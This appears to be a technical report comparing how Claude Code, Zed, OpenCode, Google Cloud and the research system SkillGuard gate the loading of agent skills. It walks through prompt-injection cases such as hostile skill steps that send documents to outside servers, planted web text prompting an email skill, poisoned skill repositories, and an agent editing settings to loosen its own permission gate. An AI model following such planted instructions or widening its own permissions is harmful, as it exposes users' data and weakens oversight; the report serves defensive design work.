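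### What a project can still switch on in Claude Code

Claude Code now treats the contents of a project's shared settings file differently according to what they could do:

| Setting in the project's file | What Claude Code does |
| :- | :- |
| Deny and ask rules | Applies them at once |
| Allow rules and extra directories | Waits until the user trusts the folder |
| Start in auto mode | Ignores the value and uses the built-in starting mode |
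| Start in `bypassPermissions` | Ignores the value and starts in Manual mode |
| Start in any other mode | Applies the value |
| Relabel the menu of models | Ignores the value |

Anthropic says that when a project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code falls back to its built-in starting mode rather than to the user's own preference. For interactive terminal sessions, that built-in mode is now auto mode. On a plain reading of the rules, if a developer has chosen Manual mode for all their work and opens such a project, Claude Code ignores the project's setting but starts in auto mode anyway. The developer can prevent this by choosing the mode on the command line, but falling back to their saved preference would be a better default.

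A project can still select `acceptEdits`, which automatically approves file edits and some file commands, including deletion, within the working directory. This is much less dangerous than skipping every prompt, but it removes a check for users who prefer to approve each edit.

In the remaining route, the agent edits the settings itself, perhaps because a loaded skill led it to. Claude Code guards against this with protected paths, which include the `.claude` folder, the project's list of MCP servers, and files that other programs run or use as configuration, such as shell startup scripts. In `bypassPermissions` mode, though, the agent can write to these paths without a prompt.

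In the modes that prompt, the user can choose to allow edits to the project's `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. This choice deserves more caution than its wording suggests, because Claude Code applies edited permission rules to a running session, so an agent with this approval could loosen its own gate. go-steer is stricter, since earlier approvals don't apply to its control files.

### What the limits cost teams

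The limit on auto mode now has little effect on teams, because interactive terminal and VS Code sessions usually start in that mode anyway. The limit on `bypassPermissions` matters more, because a team that works only in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using that mode, can't switch it on through the repository. Each developer has to choose it, or an administrator has to set it for the organization. Larger companies usually have central settings already, but a small open-source project probably doesn't, and its volunteers have no administrator in common.

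Trust prompts are less of a burden, since each developer normally answers once per project. They cause more trouble in automated runs. Suppose a team commits a rule that allows `npm test`, then starts Claude Code from a script on a new server. The trust dialog never appears, so Claude Code skips the rule and prints a warning. In recent versions, such runs start in Manual mode unless configured otherwise, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval. The agent can't run the tests until someone marks the folder as trusted by hand or supplies the rule another way.

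Gemini CLI's users faced a similar disruption. Google warned that workflows relying on automatic trust would stop loading their project settings, and that some relying on the loose allowlist might fail without any error message. Such a failure could easily go unnoticed in a nightly job. The disruption is still reasonable for a server that handles strangers' code, but a team working only on its own private repository got little benefit from the change.

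Even with these limits, Claude Code's scripted runs aren't safe by default in an unfamiliar repository. They skip the project's allow rules, but Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what else the project may run, and its instructions imply that hooks can still load. Disabling hooks in personal settings isn't enough, because the project's settings override those and can turn hooks back on. The user has to disable them on the command line for that run, or start Claude Code with an option that ignores the project's settings files and server list. That option also discards any useful configuration the team put there.

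## Three systems that check the loading call: Zed, OpenCode and Google Cloud

A trust prompt applies one answer to everything in a folder. A rule for the call that loads a skill is narrower, and the gate enforces it alongside its rules for shell commands and file edits. The code editor Zed, the open-source programming agent OpenCode and a Google Cloud service for companies' agents all offer such a rule. By default, Zed asks the user, OpenCode lets the skill load, and Google Cloud has a language model decide. None of these rules depends on the text that the call is about to load.

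### What happens by default

Zed added skills to its agent in version 1.4.2, released on May 27, 2026, according to Zed's *Releases* (2026). The model loads a skill by calling a tool named `skill`. According to Zed's *Skills*, Zed then asks the user for permission if they created or installed the skill themselves. Skills that ship with Zed and skills that the user picks by name load without a prompt.

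Both exemptions seem reasonable. Anyone who runs Zed already trusts its developers with much more than a skill, and picking a skill by name shows consent as well as it does in Gemini CLI. In both programs, a project's skill replaces a personal one of the same name, so a user could load the project's skill by mistake. Zed reduces this risk by ignoring a project's skills until the user trusts the folder. It also shows a skill picked by name as a button that opens the file.

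Users can accidentally turn off the prompt for skills. The first sample configuration in Zed's *Tool Permissions* allows every tool by default and requires confirmation only for the terminal. Someone who copies it to avoid prompts about file edits also turns off the prompts about skills, unless the `skill` tool has its own default.

A skill in OpenCode can be set to `allow`, `ask` or `deny`. In version 2, skills load without a prompt until someone adds a rule, because every agent starts with a rule that allows all actions except reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. OpenCode's *Permissions* gives `ask` as the result when no rule matches, but the starting rules already cover every action. Version 1 also set most permissions to `allow`.

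The same default covers shell commands and file edits, so OpenCode's standard configuration checks very few of the actions that might follow a load. Even the planning agent's policy blocks only edits outside a plans folder, so the agent can still load skills and run shell commands without a prompt. Gemini CLI's plan mode, by contrast, blocks shell commands.

Google Cloud's product, semantic governance policy, uses a policy engine to allow or deny each tool call that an agent's model proposes. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the engine checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with rules an administrator wrote in plain English. The first check is on by default, so the engine can deny a call to load an irrelevant skill even if no rule mentions skills.

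The four questions from the start of the report have these answers for the three systems:

| Question | Zed | OpenCode | Google Cloud |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Does loading do more than add text? | Not according to its documentation | It also lists up to ten of the skill's files | It makes the skill's tools executable |
| Can the skill's file pre-approve tools? | Not at present | No such field documented | No such field documented |
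| Does the rule detect changed text? | No | No | No |
| Does the gate check later actions? | Yes, usually with a prompt | Rarely, by default | Yes, with the same engine |

### What a name or a path proves

Zed compares its rules with the full path to a skill's SKILL.md file. OpenCode compares its rules with the skill's ID, which version 2 takes from the file's location. According to OpenCode's *Skills*, a skill in a folder called `release` has the ID `release` whatever name the file declares. An author therefore can't give a skill another skill's permissions just by changing its declared name.

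A path shows where a file is, but not who wrote it or what it contains. Zed's sample rule for skills allows any path that ends in `/code-review/SKILL.md`. This covers both the user's own code review skill and one in any project the user has trusted, and the project's version takes precedence. A rule with the full path to the user's own skill would avoid this, because a project's version would then trigger a permission prompt.

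OpenCode can't make that distinction by ID, since both versions would be called `code-review`. It selects the version with the higher precedence, then checks the rule for that ID. OpenCode limits saved approvals to one project, so approving the skill in one repository doesn't approve a stranger's version in another. However, a rule in the user's general configuration isn't limited to one project.

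Approvals also remain in effect when a skill's text changes. Zed applies edits to a skill immediately. OpenCode can fetch skills from a web catalog. When the publisher raises a skill's version number, OpenCode downloads the new files, but the skill's ID stays the same and any approval still applies. Zed requires explicit authorization before its agent edits a skill file, which makes it harder for one skill to rewrite another. This requirement doesn't help when a colleague's change arrives with the rest of a repository.

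Checking a hash at loading would reveal such changes. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a related design in which a language model inspects a skill's content before its first use. The software saves the verdict and repeats the inspection only if the content changes. Zed and OpenCode could adopt a similar design without adding many prompts.

Zed's list of permission-gated tools includes `skill` but not file reading, so a skill's text might reach the model without a permission prompt.

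### How many prompts users see

Suppose a developer uses the same ten skills in five projects. In Zed, they could choose to always allow each skill when prompted, answering ten prompts in total, provided Zed can work out a safe pattern for each one. From the same menu, they could instead always allow the `skill` tool, which ends the prompts after one answer. That choice also covers every skill they install later, unless a stricter rule applies.

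In OpenCode, a developer who sets skills to `ask` could see up to 50 prompts, because each saved approval applies to a single project. Version 1 kept approvals only for the current session, so it would have prompted more often. Version 1 also had an auto mode that approved everything except calls under a `deny` rule, so setting skills to `ask` had no effect in that mode.

A developer might read ten prompts spread over several weeks, but is more likely to approve fifty without reading them, given how readily people accept prompts. Most of the fifty would also be about a skill the developer had already approved in another project. For a personal skill that hasn't changed, the extra prompts add little protection.

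Google's engine prompts nobody. The work falls on an administrator, who has to write the rules and deal with complaints about wrongly blocked calls.

### Why OpenCode hides denied skills

A `deny` rule in OpenCode blocks the loading call and removes the skill from the list that the model sees. The feature's first release only blocked the call. malhashemi (2025) proposed filtering the list by permission in *feat: add native skill tool with permission system*, but a maintainer removed the filter before merging the change on December 22. The model could therefore see a denied skill, try to load it and get a refusal. A follow-up added the filter in the next release.

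The Agent Skills guide recommends hiding denied skills because the model would otherwise waste turns on them. Hiding them also improves security, because a listed skill's description reaches the model before any loading call. Under `ask`, OpenCode lists the skill and prompts the user only when the model tries to load it. Even if the user refuses, the description has already been in the model's context, much like an MCP tool description. Zed's prompt has the same limitation, except that Zed doesn't list skills from projects the user hasn't trusted.

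A skill's author can hide it from the model's list by setting `opencode/autoinvoke` to false, but it can still be loaded by its exact ID. Blocking a skill requires the `deny` rule.

OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a user who denies `internal-*` and adds a rule after it allowing all skills undoes the denial. In Zed, a deny rule overrides an allow rule regardless of order. OpenCode also has a separate kind of policy that can only deny, which an organization can use to block something that a repository's configuration would allow.

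Google's engine can refuse a call to `list_skills`, but it checks the proposed call, not its result, so it presumably can't remove one skill from the list while leaving the others.

### Refusing a skill after the agent has read the web

Google's example covers agents built with its Agent Development Kit (ADK), where skills use four main tools. `list_skills` shows the available skills, `load_skill` loads one, `load_skill_resource` retrieves a file from one, and `run_skill_script` runs a script from one. The policy engine can check all four because each is an ordinary tool call.

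In the example, Google Cloud gives the agent a rule that takes the earlier conversation into account. The agent may not load a skill that can send messages or write to outside systems if the conversation contains text from web pages, incoming email or uploaded documents. Suppose a user asks such an agent to compare prices on several suppliers' websites:

1. The agent fetches the pages, and their text becomes part of the conversation history.
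2. The model proposes loading a skill called `send_email`. It may be following an instruction planted in one of the pages, or it may simply be trying to share the results.
3. The Agent Gateway, software between the agent and its model, intercepts the response and sends the proposed call, the rules and the history to the policy engine.
4. The engine finds web content in the history, judges that the skill can send messages, and denies the call.
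5. The gateway removes the call from the response and adds the reason for the denial, so that the agent can explain it to the user.

Denying the loading call also blocks the skill's tools. According to ADK's *Google Cloud Skill Registry*, loading a skill from the registry adds its instructions to the system prompt and makes its tools and scripts executable. The agent therefore can't use the skill's email tool until the skill loads. The engine checks any later attempt against the same history, so if its decisions are consistent, the tool should stay unavailable for the rest of the session.

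One important advantage of Google's loading check over a prompt is that it automatically accounts for untrusted text the agent has already read. A user who sees a prompt for `send_email` would have to remember that the agent had read a stranger's web page twenty minutes earlier. Google's rule addresses the combination of untrusted text and a way to send data out, while a rule based on a skill's name produces the same result in every session.

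But if the agent loads `send_email` before it reads the web pages, the conversation contains no untrusted text when the engine checks the loading call. The email tool is then already available when the untrusted text arrives. An administrator who wants to cover both orders needs a second rule, on sending the email itself.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. If the user asks the agent to compare prices and email the result to a colleague, loading the skill fits the request but still breaks the rule. A narrower rule would let the skill load and allow messages only to addresses the user has supplied. This would allow the email to the colleague, but it checks the action and offers no protection from the skill's own instructions.

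Under ADK's default wording, the model must follow a skill's instructions exactly. Gemini CLI's wording is less strict.

### When a model makes the decision

Google publishes no error rates for its engine, but research on other language-model judges gives some reason for caution. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents for policy violations, compared a model judge's findings with labels from two of its authors on 207 cases, under four policies that were hard to reduce to fixed rules. The judge found violations in 77 percent of the cases, and the authors found them in 20 percent. The judge missed only four violations but wrongly flagged 121 cases, roughly three-quarters of all those it flagged.

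A judge like that would be safe but almost unusable as a loading check. The result doesn't transfer directly to Google's engine, because the engine may use a better model and the four policies were unusually subjective. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code had the opposite weakness, so an administrator can't assume that Google's engine will follow either pattern.

The engine will probably make some errors because its documented inputs don't include the contents of a skill that hasn't loaded yet. It receives the user's request, the conversation history, the rules, the available tools and the proposed call. The name `send_email` indicates what the call does, but a skill called `weekly-report` might also email its results, and the engine would have to get that information from a description elsewhere in the conversation.

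The history also contains the untrusted text that the rule is meant to guard against. Anthropic withholds such text from its own classifier. Google's engine needs a record of whether the agent has read a web page, which ordinary software could store as a yes-or-no value. The language model would then only have to judge what the skill can do.

Google Cloud warns that the engine handles exact limits in a rule better than words like "reasonable", and that it shortens long tool descriptions. In one of Google's examples, the engine accepts a user's statement that a manager has approved a campaign. A rule that exempts approved skills would therefore depend on what people say in the conversation, unless another system confirmed the approval.

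*NOMOS* (2026) instead compiles a written policy into fixed checks before the agent runs. This makes decisions more predictable, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a fixed rule with a missing exception can still give the wrong answer. *ToolGuardian* also notes that a judging model uses tokens for every decision. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows 1,859 tokens for one evaluation. At that rate, checking four separate steps (listing the skills, loading one, reading a file and running a script) would take about 7,400 tokens, and long conversations would use more.

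Google offers a dry run mode, which logs the engine's verdicts without blocking anything. A company could review a few hundred of its logged loading calls by hand to estimate the engine's error rates before enforcing a rule. This is worth doing, although the engine protects nothing during the trial. The engine also requires agents to call their models without streaming, so users can't watch an answer appear as the model writes it.

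Zed and OpenCode avoid a judging model's errors by using fixed patterns, and Zed includes a tool for testing those patterns. Neither company's documentation reports testing how many harmful skills its loading check stops or how often users approve a harmful skill. The NOMOS evaluation wouldn't provide these figures even for a similar gate, because its measure excludes read-only calls.

### What a loading check leaves to the action check

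Google's documentation describes an attack that a loading rule would probably miss. An attacker with access to a company's skill repository changes a skill so that it adds a harmful package to every installation. The skill's name is unchanged and the user's request is genuine, so the loading call looks normal. A separate rule limits the installation tool to four named packages. When the model tries to add another, the engine denies the call without having to detect the change to the skill.

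The loading check still matters for skills that slant the agent's written answers. Google's engine does not check ordinary conversation, so loading may be the last point where it can intervene.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends keeping a skill's guidance separate from the decision about what each action may do. Zed largely does this. Approving a skill doesn't approve the shell commands it recommends, which go through the terminal's own rules. Users can also turn on a sandbox for the terminal, although Zed notes that the sandbox doesn't cover the tool that fetches web pages.

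This separation depends partly on which fields Zed reads from a skill's file. Zed currently supports only three, none of which grants permissions, but it plans to support others from the Agent Skills specification. If it adds `allowed-tools` and treats it as granting permission, as Claude Code does, approving a skill will also approve some later actions. The loading prompt would then need to list those actions.

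SIGIL, by Shen and colleagues, combines the two kinds of check. It compares hashes and also limits what the agent may do once skills have loaded. By default, when several skills are active, only the permissions they share apply, so one skill can't automatically use another's broader permissions.

An OpenCode user who sets skills to `ask` but keeps the other defaults is prompted before a skill loads, but almost never before the agent acts. Approving a skill then means accepting nearly anything it leads the agent to do. If that user added only one rule, a prompt before shell commands would probably be more useful than a prompt before skills, because it would apply whether the command came from a skill, a web page or the model's own mistake.

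## SkillGuard: permissions declared by each skill

Zed, OpenCode and Google Cloud keep their rules separate from the skills they apply to. SkillGuard, a research system first published in June 2026, instead gives each skill a list of the permissions it needs and blocks later calls that go beyond the session's permissions. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from Android, where every app declares its permissions before it runs. In the paper's tests, successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 across 300 runs. But the lists described clean versions of the skills, so no attacker had influenced what they said.

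### What a manifest declares

Each skill declares its permissions in a JSON file called a manifest. Each entry names a capability, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and gives it one of three effects: allow, confirm (ask the user) or deny. An entry can also include constraints, such as limiting the skill to files inside the workspace. The remaining fields are a priority, which settles conflicts between entries, and a human-readable message.

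Capabilities are independent of each agent's tool names. SkillGuard runs through hooks in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and only the table matching tool names to capabilities differs between them.

The vocabulary covers 21 kinds of protected object, including files, source code, web access, secrets and subagents. To test it, Pan and colleagues read 1,260 marketplace skills and found 784 with explicit instructions to act on some resource. All but one of the 1,408 resources they noted fitted the vocabulary. This is limited evidence of the vocabulary's usefulness, because a category as broad as "file" fits many things and may still be too coarse for a useful rule.

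A manifest limits what a skill can do, whereas Claude Code's `allowed-tools` field only removes permission prompts. If the manifest leaves out web access, the skill needs permission from somewhere else to make a web request.

A skill's manifest also grants permissions, because most capabilities it declares run without a permission prompt unless SkillGuard rates them dangerous. Loading a skill therefore changes what the permission check allows.

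### Context and side effects

Pan and colleagues distinguish a skill's influence on the agent's context from the actions it leads the agent to take. A skill can add instructions, retrieved documents or saved memories to the context before the agent does anything visible. SkillGuard describes both with one vocabulary, so loading outside content counts as a capability, just as running a command or starting a subagent does.

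The control over context is the weaker of the two. A manifest can stop a skill from loading another document, but SkillGuard doesn't assess the instructions in the text it lets through. In one test case, an added instruction led the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document it was editing. This required only the file permissions that the legitimate task also needed, so no rule applied.

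### Which skill a call belongs to

When a session starts, a hook sets up SkillGuard's policy, which includes defaults for the workspace. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds that skill's manifest. Before each tool call, another hook translates the call into a capability and looks for a matching entry among the defaults, the manifests and any user approvals.

That lookup covers the whole session. SkillGuard logs the source of each decision, but as described, the decision doesn't depend on which skill prompted the call. If a user has loaded a calendar skill that may use the web and a tax skill that may only read files, a web request prompted by the tax skill could pass under the calendar skill's entry. Skills loaded in the same session therefore seem to share permissions in practice, even though each skill declares its own.

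Better attribution would be difficult because the model reads all the loaded skills together, and its calls don't normally identify the text that prompted them. Pandey and colleagues had this problem when they ran marketplace skills in a sandbox. For the smaller group of skills that also had control runs, shell use and environment access appeared in every control, so neither could be attributed to the skill. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making causal claims about skills only when experiments support them.

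*Harnessing Agent Skills* proposes recording, for each run, which skills and versions took part and how they were related. This would help incident investigators narrow down which skills could be responsible. It would be less useful for a permission check, which has to decide before the call runs.

### From installation to refusal

One of the test cases involves an ordinary skill for editing Word documents.

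1. A user installs the skill with its manifest. The manifest permits what the editing work needs, such as reading files, but doesn't mention sending data to the web.
2. The agent loads the skill, and SkillGuard adds the manifest's entries to the session's policy.
3. The user requests some edits. The agent unpacks the document, changes it with a short Python script and packs it up again. These calls match declared capabilities, so they run.
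4. The skill's instructions also contain an extra step that an attacker has added. It looks like a backup but sends the document to an outside server.
5. The agent tries to run the script for that step. The command passes the ordinary check on shell use, so SkillGuard has a second, read-only agent examine the command and the script to work out which capabilities they need. One of them is `POST_WEB`.
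6. The session has no entry for `POST_WEB`, and SkillGuard blocks the command before the script starts.

The fifth step examines what a script does, which most gates don't check. SkillGuard blocks the command if the examination fails to finish, but an examination can also finish and be wrong. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes that text in a hostile skill can steer any model that reads it, which would include a model inspecting the skill's scripts.

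### When the user has to decide

Pan and colleagues give two different rules for the request in the sixth step. In their description of access control, SkillGuard asks the user to decide on undeclared requests, as well as requests that break a constraint or need a dangerous permission. In their description of enforcement, it blocks any request without a matching entry, and the tests followed this second rule.

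When prompted, a user can allow the request once, allow it for the session, or deny it. A session approval keeps the constraints of the entry it came from, so approving writes to one folder doesn't allow writes to others. An undeclared request has no such entry, so it isn't clear what would limit its session approval.

No user took part in the tests. The researchers approved every request that a manifest declared, and they argue that their results are therefore a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, since a real user might refuse a suspicious request. That is true for declared requests, but the tests blocked undeclared ones outright. If SkillGuard asked users about undeclared requests instead, it could do considerably worse than it did in the tests, because people accept most permission prompts.

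The paper doesn't report how many prompts users would see, but the manifests average 7.4 permissions per skill, and about 53 percent of the permissions rated in marketplace skills were dangerous. If the manifests contain a similar share of dangerous permissions, a user would answer roughly four prompts per skill in each session, even when choosing the session-wide option every time. That seems tolerable for a user with one skill but not for a user with ten.

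### What the tests found

The tests used 50 cases from Skill-Inject, each with a clean skill and two altered versions. The harmful instruction blends in with the task in the "contextual" version and stands out in the "obvious" one. (The paper calls the cases 50 skills, but it reports 171 manifest entries at 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 skills, the number in Skill-Inject.) Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Codex ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Code ran Haiku 4.5, all fairly small models. Sonnet 4.6 judged the outcomes.

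The table compares each agent without SkillGuard and with it.

| Agent | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

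Overall, the attack success rate fell from 35.3 to 20.7 percent for contextual attacks and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent for obvious ones. The first version of the paper reported smaller reductions, from 32.4 to 23.0 percent and from 25.6 to 16.7 percent.

These reductions are useful, but Gemini CLI still carried out more than half of the contextual attacks. Few attacks succeeded against Claude Code even without SkillGuard, so its results are weak evidence of how well SkillGuard works. Pan and colleagues attribute that low rate partly to Claude Code failing to finish complicated tasks.

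All the lost tasks were in Codex, where SkillGuard probably blocked legitimate steps that were missing from the manifest. The task figures come from runs with contextual attacks, so they don't directly measure how often SkillGuard would interfere with a clean skill.

The tests also compared SkillGuard only with agents that had no guard, so they don't show whether a manifest works better than a sandbox without network access or the permission prompts these agents already have. Fujinuma and colleagues' filter, which removed harmful text as skills loaded, achieved a larger reduction on Skill-Inject, though with a different model and more cases.

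Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill needed. An email skill must be able to send email, for instance, so SkillGuard couldn't distinguish sending a message the user wanted from forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger. The researchers suggest limiting web permissions to particular domains or addresses. They also acknowledge that a model judge can misclassify borderline cases and that cost kept them from testing the largest models.

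Agents used 24.7 percent more tokens on average with SkillGuard. Its effect on running time varied by agent. Claude Code's average run fell from 338 to 193 seconds, mostly because it tended to stop after a refusal. Codex looked for another way to continue, and its average rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Gemini CLI's average rose from 258 to 343 seconds, an increase of 33 percent, although the paper gives 42.3 percent. Because these runs included attacks, they aren't a good guide to the delay in normal use.

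### When the author asks for too much

The strongest reason to doubt these results is that a skill's author would normally write its manifest. In the tests, a harmful instruction often needed a permission that an honest manifest didn't declare. A hostile author could declare web access from the start, and SkillGuard would then let the skill send the document in the earlier example off the machine, or do so after one prompt if the permission counted as dangerous.

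Honest skill authors may also request more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues studied 770 skills that pre-approved tools, comparing each skill's list with what its files could do. They found that 457 skills understated their capabilities and 304 overstated them, including 157 that did both. Only 166 matched. Developers of Android apps and browser extensions, by contrast, typically request more than they need. The researchers explain that those platforms enforce permissions, while a skill can use tools it never listed. Under a system like SkillGuard, an omission could break the skill, so skill authors would probably start to overstate too.

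Even a careful author can't write a fixed manifest that is right for every task, because it permits the same actions whatever the user asks for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that analyzes a code repository, collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to an outside service. These actions are fine if the user asked for a shared report, but excessive if they only wanted a local summary.

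Wu and colleagues found that 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills (9.6 percent) took actions that a test task either didn't authorize or didn't need. Their system rewrites such skills so that the extra actions run only when the task calls for them. In their evaluation, this removed 88.6 percent of the excessive actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded. This approach fits the problem better than a fixed list, but someone has to analyze and rewrite each skill first.

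A reviewer could also test a manifest by removing permissions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aletheia* with repository rule files, which give coding agents standing instructions for a project. Their system runs a task with all the requested permissions, then repeats it without one of them. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 hostile files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, and cost an average of 22 cents per file.

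The same approach should work reasonably well for skills, although nobody appears to have tested it on them. It needs good tests that the skill's author didn't write. It also shows only that a permission was unnecessary for the tasks tested, so removing every such permission could break a rarely used feature.

A model could write the manifest instead of the skill's author. The first version of the SkillGuard paper reported an F1 score of 91.0 percent for automatically written manifests. The F1 score penalizes both missing and surplus permissions. But *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a finding that coding agents often omit permissions a task needs and grant ones it doesn't. It also describes training a model to give its subagents narrower access. Training raised the precision of the file permissions the model granted from 35.4 to 59.5 percent, which still left a good deal of surplus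 access.

Users and administrators can set limits that no manifest may exceed. SkillGuard already has default rules for each workspace, and an administrator could use them to deny web access except to the company's services. This works only if a skill's author can't give a manifest entry a higher priority than the administrator's rule.

*RuntimeTickets* goes further and gives the skill's author no say in the permissions. The software that runs the agent fixes who may receive the output and how much the skill may send or spend, and it monitors every outbound connection through a proxy. In the email case, a list of permitted recipients should have stopped the forwarding. But someone has to know the recipients beforehand, which is easy for a weekly report and much harder for an assistant that answers new customers.

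These limits can also become outdated when the skill changes. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the running code, including all its dependencies, is the code that received the permission.

### When acceptable skills combine harmfully

Checking each manifest separately isn't enough, because an agent can use several skills in one session. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills that seemed harmless when tested alone could lead to harm when an agent used them together.

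*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common risky combinations are, using 211,575 pairs of ClawHub skills that had each passed an individual check. A scanner flagged 22 percent of the pairs, but a human review of a sample suggested that only about 4 percent of all pairs posed a real risk. Someone with 20 such skills has 190 pairs. At these rates, the scanner would flag about 42 of the 190, and roughly eight of the 190 would be risky.

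The 4 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on one reviewer, who saw two models' verdicts before deciding. It also doesn't measure how often harm occurs. When Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed, the models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Whether an agent does what its installed skills make possible depends heavily on the model.

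SkillGuard's shared pool of permissions is a poor fit for this problem because each skill that loads can add to what the whole session may do. By default, SIGIL applies only the permissions that all active skills share, which is safer but blocks a lot of ordinary work. For example, a spreadsheet skill that calculates totals and an email skill that sends them may share neither the permission to read the spreadsheet nor the permission to send the message.

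*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a less drastic rule, which prevents an agent from holding two permissions at the same time if they are dangerous together. SkillGuard could probably add this fairly easily, since it already keeps one policy for the session and could check that policy whenever a manifest is added. Wang and colleagues propose a similar check at installation, which takes less than a millisecond. Given how many of their scanner's flags were false alarms, the check would work better as a warning than as an automatic refusal.

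These rules still don't distinguish a combination the user wants from one they don't. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that records where each value in a session came from and compares every call with what the user requested. In principle, it could let the agent send the spreadsheet totals only to a colleague the user had named. But the published experiments tested a looser configuration than the one its formal guarantees cover, so they don't show how the strict version would perform.

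Wang and colleagues also suggest asking the user when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill that can use the network. This would produce far fewer prompts than asking about every network call, and each prompt would concern something the user could judge. But the software would need to identify the skill responsible for each step, and SkillGuard's permission decisions don't currently use that information.
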